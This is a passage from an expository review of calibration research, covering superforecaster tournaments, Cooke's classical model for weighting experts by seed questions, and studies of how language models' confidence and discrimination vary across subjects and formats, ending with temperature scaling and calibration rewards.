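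But the winning method was a formula that combined forecasts by giving more weight to people with better records, then pushing the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. To see why the second step helps, suppose two people start at 50% and each has a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces should say 84%, but the two forecasts average only 70%. Any group of generalists or specialists whose members know different things can gain from such a formula.

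The two groups did about equally well when both used prediction markets, and a simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The formula may therefore explain much of the 35% advantage. How far the formula should push the probabilities also depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so a setting tuned to geopolitical questions might not suit another subject.

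Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied to Arb. They confirmed the 34.7% advantage on 139 questions but agreed that the winning method had combined superforecasters' forecasts with those of ordinary volunteers. They said the company had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

Their best indirect evidence came from the following year, when superforecasters had their own prediction market. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the winning formula's. A superforecasters' market might also have matched the formula a year earlier, in which case it would have beaten the analysts' market. That is a reasonable guess, but the questions and forecasters had changed, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally accurate.

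Even a direct comparison with the analysts might not have tested superforecasters against specialists. In the discussion of Arb's review, Christian Ruhl pointed out that intelligence analysts tend to specialise, while the tournament's questions covered many topics. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble. If many analysts did this, the comparison was partly between two groups forecasting outside their own fields.

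Arb suspected that expertise matters more in technical subjects such as machine learning, but was unsure. A fairer test would give specialists and proven generalists the same questions in the specialists' field, as the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. It would also score each person's calibration separately from their accuracy.

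## Do test questions show which experts to trust?

A tournament record takes months or years to build, and most of the specialists whom governments consult about ice sheets, epidemics or nuclear accidents don't have one. Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for questioning such specialists and combining their answers. In some of these methods, the organisers first test the experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and then give more weight to those who did well.

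### Reputation as a guide

Organisers could rely on reputation instead of testing experts. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, examined this option in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants described their experience to one another, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to answer factual questions about their field. Self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average ratings people received from others, and more experienced people received higher ratings.

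The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between experts' ratings and the errors in their best guesses ranged from −0.39 to 0.22. A negative correlation means that higher-rated experts tended to be more accurate. After the experts discussed the questions and answered again, the correlation ranged from −0.47 to 0.12. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

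But each workshop had at most 25 people and 10 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. Pooling the six correlations gives about −0.19 before the discussion and −0.18 after it, which suggests reputation may be slightly informative. Burgman and colleagues scored only best guesses, so their results don't show whether respected experts are better calibrated.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* compared calibration among 76 participants in a study of natural resource management. Age, academic title and type of employer made no clear difference. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who hadn't, but the study compared so many characteristics that this difference could be due to chance.

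### How Cooke's classical model works

The best-known way to test experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues introduced in the late 1980s. An expert gives three numbers, called quantiles, for each unknown quantity. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. She answers about ten seed questions this way, as well as the target questions, which are the ones the organisers want answered.

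If she is calibrated, then on average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 of the ten true seed values will fall into the four intervals. Suppose the actual counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so half of the values lie outside her 90% ranges. The model measures the mismatch with

$$T=2N\sum_{k} s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of seeds, $s_k$ is the share of true values in interval $k$ and $p_k$ is the share expected there. In this case

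$$T=20\,(0.3\ln 6+0.2\ln 0.444+0.3\ln 0.667+0.2\ln 4)=10.62.$$

Her calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large. If the seeds are independent, $T$ roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals, which gives a score of 0.014. The approximation is loose with only ten seeds, and an exact calculation gives just under 0.01. A higher score is better, whereas a lower value is better for the calibration term of the Brier score. The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1.

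A p-value measures how strong the evidence is that an expert is miscalibrated, not how large her error is. If she had answered 20 seeds with the same proportions in each interval, her score would have been about 0.0001, so calibration scores from panels with different numbers of seeds are not comparable.

An expert could be calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each seed, the organisers find the smallest range that contains the true value and every expert's quantiles, and extend it by 10% at each end. If interval $k$ covers a share $r_k$ of that range, the expert's information on the seed is

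$$\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and her score is the average over all the seeds. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 earn 1.15, while quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 earn only 0.04.

Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her information score. Suppose the expert in the example has an information score of 1.15, and a colleague has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.5. Their products are 0.016 and 0.415, so the colleague gets 96% of the weight. Calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does, because calibration scores within a small panel can differ by a factor of 10,000. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

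Finally, experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. To choose the cutoff, the organisers try different values and score the combined forecast from each on the seed questions, as if it were another expert. They keep the cutoff whose forecast has the highest product of calibration and information scores, which typically leaves one or two experts with almost all the weight. The Good Judgment Project was similarly selective in choosing its superforecasters.

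Most experts do badly on the calibration score. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) analysed 45 published studies with 453 experts and found that 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. If all the experts had been calibrated and the test questions independent, about 5% would have scored that low.

The classical model can prefer a different expert from the one with the best Brier score. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) describes two hypothetical rain forecasters who each say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on the days she gives less than 50% and always rains on the rest. Her Brier score is better, at 0.08 compared with 0.17, because she separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, but the classical model would give nearly all the weight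 to the first forecaster. That weighting makes sense only for someone who must use the probabilities as stated.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

The model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, as Hanea and Nane (2021) write in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Organisers can rarely check this, because they consult experts about quantities that nobody can measure yet.

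Early tests compared performance weights with equal weights on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights did better on this test in 32 of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that such a test favours Cooke's method because it uses the method's own scoring formula and the questions to which the weights were fitted.

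Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights, and whether it rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question. On a short test, it may not. An expert answering ten questions could give eight ranges that were almost sure to contain the answer and two that were sure to miss, one too high and one too low. If four of the eight answers inside her ranges were above her medians and four below, she would get the maximum calibration score of 0.83, though her wide ranges would lower her information score. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only in the long run.

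Clemen tested the weights on new questions by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the others, and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

Cooke objected that removing one seed favours the experts who did badly on it. Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with two experts forecasting coin tosses. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, their records are equally good, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head likewise gives that head a 32% chance. A fair test would find that performance weights do as well as equal weights here, but removing one toss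 at a time makes them look much worse.

Cooke instead split the seeds in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons from 13 studies. If neither method were better, the chance of at least 20 wins would be about 0.005. (Cooke gives 0.0012, which is the chance of at least 21.) However, these comparisons scored forecasts on the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, performance weights had 13 wins, 7 losses and 6 ties, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Their forecasts were more informative in 22 of the 26 comparisons.

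Larger studies found the same pattern. In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 45. The median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. But these predictions came from repeatedly dividing the same seeds, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

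Colson and Cooke applied the method to the 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. On average, their product of calibration and information was 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 when the same seeds set and tested the weights. Much of the original advantage therefore probably came from fitting the weights to the seeds, although scores can also differ less when the test uses only two or three seeds.

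The remaining advantage came from information. Performance weights roughly doubled the information score, but their calibration score was only about 75% of the score for equal weights. We would expect this from shifting weight to a few people. When experts disagree, an equal average of their distributions is wide, so it often contains the true value even if most of them are overconfident. A forecast based on one or two experts is less likely to be wide enough to do so. Colson and Cooke consider the loss in calibration small compared with the differences between individual experts, but the results don't show that seed questions make the combined forecast better calibrated.

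There is better evidence that some experts really do perform better than others. Randomly reshuffling answers among the members of real panels produces smaller differences between experts than the actual ones, so luck can't explain all the differences. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions also had a larger advantage over weighting them equally in studies where the best expert was well calibrated (a correlation of 0.50), while the number of experts or test questions made no clear difference. In San Diego, one of the 33 studies, performance weights beat equal weights by 0.61 to 0.36 on the questions used to set the performance weights, but scored less than half as well as equal weights on the questions left out.

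The cutoff may waste some of the information from the seeds. In one of Calleo's simulations, eight experts answered 20 seeds and then new questions in the same field, with the same biases throughout. Performance weights without a cutoff reduced the forecast error by 16 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual cutoff, the change in error ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. Relying on the one or two best scorers can therefore lose most of the benefit, even when experts' miscalibration carries over perfectly.

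All of the tests on real experts used performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others in the same study. The questions shared a format and a field, so the tests measure whether performance carries over within a field. They provide no direct evidence about whether a good score on questions about volcanoes is a reason to trust an expert on epidemics, or even on eruptions over the next century if the questions were about last year's.

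### Why same-field seeds are worth less than they seem

Hanea and Nane's ideal seed is a prediction in the same field as the target. If the target is the percentage of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good seed would be the percentage in a recent year for which the official report is due a month after the experts answer. The next best seeds are questions about past results in the same field and predictions in a neighbouring field. Past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort, though sometimes there is no alternative. When one panel had to estimate how a parasite would affect a recently infected species of oyster, the organisers used seeds about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

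Hanea and Nane say researchers don't yet know how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring fields. They also recommend asking test questions in the same format as the target questions. In two studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities depend on each other.

Seeds from one field also raise the earlier problem of questions whose answers depend on the same events. One of the panels that Calleo examined answered 21 seeds about political violence, including eight about the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks would have made most of the experts' estimates for those eight too low at once. All 15 experts who answered every seed had calibration scores below 0.001, and the model gave 98% of the weight to one of them.

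Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds carried as much information as about 11 independent ones, though the figure ranges from 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions. In two other panels, 18 seeds were equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and 20 seeds to about 11. In Calleo's model, if the errors on every pair of seeds correlate at 0.25 or more, even an unlimited number of seeds carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

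The correction can change how badly an expert seems to have done. If the ten seeds in the earlier example were worth only five, the expert's score would rise from 0.014 to 0.15, which is no longer strong evidence that she is miscalibrated. Across the 45 studies, treating the seeds as worth half their number lowers the share of experts scoring below 0.05 from 75% to 53%. The expert with the most weight changes in only 9% of studies, however.

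### Do seeds from other fields work?

Seed questions from many unrelated fields would be less correlated with each other and much easier to find. The usual argument against using them is an early experiment by Cooke and colleagues, which compared teachers at a technical training institution with students there. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that the teachers had much better calibration and information scores on technical questions. The two groups did about equally well on general-knowledge questions, so a general-knowledge test would not have revealed the teachers' advantage.

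That comparison mostly shows that knowledge of a field matters. It doesn't show whether general-knowledge seeds could separate well-calibrated specialists from overconfident ones who know just as much about the field. Organisers also have to trade the relevance of seeds against their number. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested this by weighting the answers of seven language models. With five seeds per subject, pooling the subjects gave more accurate answers than weighting the models separately for each subject, but with fifty, separate weights did better.

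Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2021), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, weighted experts separately by their performance on two sets of seed questions, one from the experts' field and one that organisers would normally consider outside it. The forecasts from the two weightings showed no appreciable difference in performance on other questions. In both cases, performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score but not on calibration.

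The combined score probably rose because the weighted forecasts were more informative, and neither kind of seed seems to have been much use for finding calibrated experts. If relevant seeds had identified experts whose calibration carried over, performance weights should have improved calibration when the seeds were relevant, but they didn't. The higher score therefore doesn't show that calibration is general enough for any seeds to work. Hemming and colleagues also found that experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields. They advise organisers who can't find relevant seeds to weight the experts equally and look for other ways to improve their judgments.

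## Is a language model equally calibrated in every subject?

Tests show that a language model's calibration varies a great deal from one subject to another. Researchers can put thousands of questions on dozens of subjects to a model in a day, whereas they rarely get to test the same human expert in several fields. It is harder to say whether the models that do best in one subject also do best in others, because the answer depends on what we measure and how we get the models to express their confidence.

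### How to get a confidence from a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, its confidence in "B" can simply be the probability it gives to that letter. For a longer answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

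If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, averaging them gives a confidence of 0.85. This average depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be true, so a model that reliably gives the right answer but could phrase it in five ways may get a low score. Token probabilities are also misleading when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. As Michael and colleagues point out, once the model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of C is close to 100%, however uncertain the earlier reasoning was.

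Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, but the answers cluster. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) found that the typical model stated 90% or more on 91% of questions from the MMLU exam. Liu and colleagues describe evidence that ratings from 0 to 20 are more informative than ratings from 0 to 100.

A researcher can also ask the model the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the replies, and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of the 20 are the same, the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes 20 times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence of 100%.

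The crudest method is to let the model keep or withdraw each answer. This measures discrimination. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.60. The method can't show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were well calibrated on various multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) describes later evidence as mixed, with models systematically overconfident when they state their confidence as a percentage.

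### How overconfidence changes with the subject

Michael and colleagues asked their eleven models about life expectancy, and also gave them true-or-false trivia, four-option science questions, reading questions from the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the law school equivalent). The models stated their confidence as a probability. The table shows confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

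| | Trivia | Science | Reading | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +8 | −5 | −14 | +50 |
| GPT-o3 | −3 | −15 | −22 | −15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +14 | −2 | −6 | +1 |
| Average of all eleven | +10 | −5 | −12 | +25 |
| Average accuracy | 82% | 96% | 94% | 59% |

The level of overconfidence clearly doesn't carry over from one subject to another. If we lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 8 points because of its record on trivia, its answers about science would go from 5 points underconfident to 13. Much of this is the hard-easy effect. The models were 92% confident on average about trivia and 91% about science, although they got far more of the science right. They were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions (84% versus 82%), although their accuracy was 36 points lower on the puzzles.

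The ranking of models is similar across subjects in one sense but not in another. The next table shows correlations across the eleven models for each pair of subjects, calculated from the published results.

| | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and science | +0.80 | −0.60 |
| Trivia and reading | +0.67 | −0.62 |
| Science and reading | +0.93 | +0.89 |

The models that were most overconfident about trivia were also the most overconfident, or the least underconfident, about science and reading. But the best-calibrated models on trivia tended to be the worst calibrated on the other two subjects. For example, GPT-o3 was less confident than the other models. This gave it the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the eleven models on trivia, where most were overconfident, but the highest on science, where most were underconfident.

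These correlations are rough because there are so few models and several are closely related. Without GPT-o3, the two correlations for trivia and science shrink to +0.61 and −0.26. The question format also differed by subject, with two possible answers for trivia and four for science. Still, the signs are what we would expect if each model has a typical level of confidence that it adjusts too little. In that case, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, a ranking of models by ECE should carry over between two subjects that most models find easy, or two they find hard, but weaken or reverse between an easy subject and a hard one.

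*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) also reports that models were more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL and Prolog, where they performed badly. They were better calibrated or even underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

Newer models still have this problem. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions about particular languages and cultures. Most of them were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported over 90% confidence. The expected calibration error was 0.34 for GPT-5.2, the best calibrated model, and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next.

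### A habit of confidence

Moran and Whiting studied models' typical level of confidence by asking 20 models, before they tried each question, whether they could answer it. The questions came from six benchmarks: one each in general knowledge, academic subjects, law and scientific programming, and two in mathematics. Models that said yes more often than others on one set of questions tended to do so on other sets, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. This evidence is narrow because the correlations compare five sets of replies from only two of the benchmarks, and some pairs of sets come from the same benchmark.

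Moran and Whiting then tested whether a model's answer reflects its own particular abilities when it says it can answer a question. If so, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions that only Claude says it can answer, and worse on questions that only Gemini says it can answer. They measured this for each pair of models with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 when they match perfectly.

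The average link was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small links disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy. On one mathematics benchmark the link was higher, at 0.072, but mainly because models trained to reason step by step often solved the problem when asked whether they could. The link was not significant between two such models, or between two models without that training.

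So the models seem to rank questions by difficulty in a similar way, but each has its own threshold for saying yes. In another test, Moran and Whiting asked one model the same yes-or-no questions 20 times and compared its replies with the average reply of all the models. On general knowledge, the average predicted which questions Claude 3 Haiku would get right better than Claude's own replies did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.62. On one mathematics benchmark, the figures for GPT-4o were 0.74 and 0.63. On academic subjects, though, GPT-4o's own replies predicted its correct answers just as well as the average did.

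Calibration could differ between subjects if a model judges whether it can answer a question by how hard the question looks. Suppose two models each predict that they can correctly answer 80% of a set of law questions and 80% of a set of chemistry questions, because the two sets look about equally hard. The first model gets 80% right in both subjects. The second learned less chemistry, so it gets 80% right in law but only 60% in chemistry. It is overconfident only in chemistry, and testing its calibration in law would not reveal the problem.

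Asking a model for a yes or no before it answers is a limited test, since the model may predict its success more accurately once it has written an answer. The text that the models wrote while deciding also contained useful information. Gemini Flash's yes-or-no replies about law questions were no better than chance (AUROC 0.47), while a simple statistical formula reached 0.79 using surface features of the question and the model's reasoning, such as length and words like "maybe".

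*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also found that confidence depends more on the model than on the question. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across six models. Within each model, confidence was barely related to whether the answer was right. The highest correlation was 0.12, for Claude Fable 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more confident when it was wrong.

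It isn't clear whether such habits weaken as models grow. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on different mixtures of data. Among models with 240 million parameters, those that were more confident on one benchmark were generally more confident on others too. Among models with 1 billion parameters, confidence depended more on the task, but both sizes are tiny by current standards.

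Similarly, people's confidence carries over between subjects better than their accuracy does, and it changes too little when questions get harder.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared discrimination across subjects for 33 models. Each model was tested in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects.

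The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0, for a pure guess, to 100, for certainty. These ratings are not quite probabilities, because a pure guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. They are therefore unsuitable for measuring calibration, but this doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on their order.

| Group of subjects | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
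| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

A system that uses a model's stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check would therefore catch fewer mistakes in formal reasoning than in applied subjects such as law and accounting, at the same rate of false alarms.

The models were least accurate in the applied subjects (83%) and most accurate in the humanities (92%), so difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way. Cacioli suggests that applied questions depend more on remembering a particular fact, which gives the model a clearer signal of whether it knows the answer. In formal reasoning, a series of plausible steps can end in a wrong answer. Cacioli did not look inside the models to test this explanation.

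The only firm result in the ranking is that applied subjects came first. They did so in all 500 resamplings of the questions, and their lead was statistically significant over every group except factual recall. The differences among the other five groups were not significant. The groups are also loose, since a model's AUROC in one subject was no more closely related to its AUROC in other subjects from the same group than in subjects from other groups.

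Some models reliably discriminate better than others overall. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, the models' AUROCs on the two halves correlated at 0.868. Twenty of the models also answered a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions, few of which were in the first sample, and their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. But both halves and both samples mixed many subjects. As with superforecasters' yearly scores, a stable average over the same mixture doesn't show that skill in one subject carries over to another.

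Across the 33 models, AUROC in one group of subjects correlates with AUROC in another at about 0.55 on average. Much of this correlation comes from four Gemma 3 models that discriminate badly in every group, and without them it is about 0.3. Noise in the measurements lowers both figures, so the true relationship is probably stronger. On this rough evidence, a model that discriminates well in one subject is likely to be better than average in others, but someone choosing between two good models for one subject would learn only a little from their results in other subjects.

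Identifying a particular model's weak subjects is even harder. Cacioli calculated each model's six AUROCs separately on two halves of its questions. The typical correlation between the two sets was only about 0.16. It would be higher if each model had a clear pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

Models may still have a subtle pattern of this kind that the measurements were too noisy to reveal. The typical model made only about 20 errors in each group, so its AUROC for a group has a margin of error of roughly 0.10, about as large as the average gap between applied subjects and formal reasoning. By the formula given earlier for combining tests, measuring these patterns with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 16,000 questions, and MMLU has only about 13,900 in the six groups.

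A few of the gaps between subjects within a single model are too large to attribute to noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.89 in applied subjects but 0.49, no better than chance, in natural science. This difference isn't visible in its overall AUROC of 0.71. GLM-5 looked unusually good in the humanities, but that result depended on only three errors, so it could be noise.

A model's AUROC can also improve because the model corrects confident errors or because it becomes less confident in the errors it still makes. The AUROC of Google's Gemma rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The newer model corrected 83% of the older one's confident errors but was almost as confident in those it repeated. The AUROC of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 0.71 to 0.80 between versions 4.1 and 4.5. Version 4.5 corrected only 35% of the earlier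 version's confident errors, but average confidence in the rest fell by 8 points. The second kind of improvement is more likely to help in new subjects, because learning the right answers to some questions shouldn't make a model better at spotting mistakes on others, while learning to doubt its mistakes might.

### Science questions and an attempted repair

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compared subjects using token probabilities and open-ended questions. Four small open models answered 5,000 trivia questions from a set called TriviaQA. The study measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right disappears once we know the model's confidence:

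$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ (entropy) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we know the model's confidence, and $I$ (mutual information) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and is sure of half its answers and unsure of the rest. The ratio is 0.28 if 80% of the sure answers and 20% of the unsure ones are right, but only 0.08 if those figures are 66% and 34%.

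| | All questions | Science and technology | Pop culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Science and technology was the weakest of six subjects for all four models. Natural science was also near the bottom in the Atlas, which used different models, multiple-choice questions and stated confidence. These results give some reason to expect models in general to be worse at detecting their own mistakes about science, but we can't yet say much about which subjects any particular model is weak in.

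These figures come from the third version of the study, published in July 2026. The first two versions used an automatic scorer that missed 53% of one model's correct answers because it didn't recognise them inside longer sentences. After the correction, an earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence largely disappeared, while the weakness in science became more consistent. Even now, about 18% of the answers the scorer rejects are correct. These mistakes make confidence look less informative than it is, so they could explain part of the gap if they are more common in science.

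Training a model on a subject where it is weak might help. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on 651 science examples meant to raise its confidence when it was right. For comparison, Cacioli trained other copies on mixed subjects or on geography.

The training changed the model's confidence but had no detectable effect on its discrimination. The gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong science answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, and it also widened in the three subjects the model hadn't trained on. Yet meta-$d'$ for science, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier for people, went from 0.66 to 0.54. The gap can widen without any gain in discrimination if, for instance, confidence rises on right answers where it was already high, while the low-confidence right answers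 remain mixed up with the wrong ones.

Cacioli first blamed a mismatch between two copies of the model. The test that had picked out science used a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and the tests after training used a more precise copy. On the same 3,000 questions, ranking four subjects by metacognitive efficiency (meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$) gave unrelated orders for the two copies. Ranking them by AUROC gave the same order for both, with science last.

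That explanation now looks doubtful. The July study dropped the efficiency ratio because it applies only to choices between two options. AUROC indicates that the training did target the right subject. But the experiment measured success with meta-$d'$, which has the same limitation, so we still don't know whether this kind of training improves discrimination.

### Does the format matter as much as the subject?

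Twenty of the models in the Atlas also took a separate test with keep-or-withdraw choices, using 452 two-option questions designed to test abilities such as attention, learning and social cognition. The rank correlation between the models' AUROCs on the two tests was 0.00, whereas it should have been positive if discrimination were a general property of a model.

Some models did very differently on the two tests. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which made its choices to keep or withdraw answers useless as a filter, but its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77, among the better results. Three Gemma 3 models made choices that distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, although their stated confidence on MMLU was almost uninformative.

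The zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 20 models, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily produce it. Many of the models also made very few errors on the second test (DeepSeek-R1 made six), which makes their scores unreliable and pulls the correlation towards zero. Above all, the questions changed as well as the format, so we can't tell which change explains the result.

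Studies that keep the questions the same show that format affects calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answers to models as their own or as the user's. Models were worse calibrated on answers presented as their own, and more confident in them by up to 19.5% on mathematics problems and 10.9% on questions about common misconceptions. The bias therefore appeared in both subjects.

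The wording of the request also has a large effect. Cacioli reanalysed data on 11 older models that had answered questions from 10 benchmarks, with 17 ways of asking for their confidence, and tested whether a confidence of 90% or more was informative. A model failed if, for example, it gave at least 90% confidence to 95% of its wrong answers. Depending on how the models were asked, between 19% and 60% of the combinations of model and benchmark failed. With the most basic request, two models failed on all ten benchmarks, so a complete lack of useful confidence can extend across benchmarks.

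Changing the format doesn't always change the result, though. Michael and colleagues could compare token probabilities with stated confidence for three models. The two gave similar calibration errors, and stated confidence was often slightly better.

It is safest to test a model on the subject and in the format it will be used for, but this gets harder as models improve and make fewer errors. By Cacioli's criteria, even a model that never withdraws a wrong answer has to make at least 35 errors before we can be confident that its choices are uninformative. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 700 questions in each subject to make that many errors.

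## Does calibration taught on one dataset hold on another?

Testing and correcting a model's confidence separately in every subject takes a lot of questions with known answers. Developers would need fewer if they could correct the model once, on a dataset they already have, and rely on that correction elsewhere. They can make the correction by adjusting the model's confidence after it answers or by training it to state better-calibrated confidence.

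### Adjusting confidence afterwards

A language model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score $z_i$ by the same number $\tau$:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence in its top answer, while a temperature below 1 raises that confidence. The top answer itself stays the same. Developers choose $\tau$ using questions with known answers, picking the value that minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

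Platt scaling adjusts a single confidence $p$ using two fitted numbers, $w$ and $b$:

$$p'=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot\text{logit}(p)+b\bigr),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability. On a question with two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $w=1/\tau$ and $b=0$. When $w$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination.

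Suppose a model answers two sets of two-option questions, with the same confidence on every question within a set. On the hard set, it is 95% confident and gets 70% right. On the easy set, it is 97% confident and gets 95% right.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Original confidence | 95% | 97% |
| With the temperature fitted on hard questions (3.5) | 70% | 73% |
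| With the temperature fitted on easy questions (1.2) | 92% | 95% |

The temperature fitted on the hard questions turns slight overconfidence on the easy ones into 22 points of underconfidence. The temperature fitted on the easy questions removes only about 3 of the 25 points of overconfidence on the hard ones.

If developers fitted Platt scaling on both sets together, it could correct both, because it has two numbers to adjust. But a curve steep enough to turn 95% into 70% and 97% into 95% would also turn 90% into 11%. A correction can therefore fit all of its data perfectly and still give absurd results for confidences just outside the range of that data.

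### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and developers adjust it so that responses with high rewards become more likely. If the reward depends only on getting the answer right, it does nothing to make the model's stated confidence honest. Damani and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty. With $c=1$ for a right answer, $c=0$ for a wrong one and $p$ for the model's stated confidence, the reward is

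$$R=c-(p-c)^2.$$

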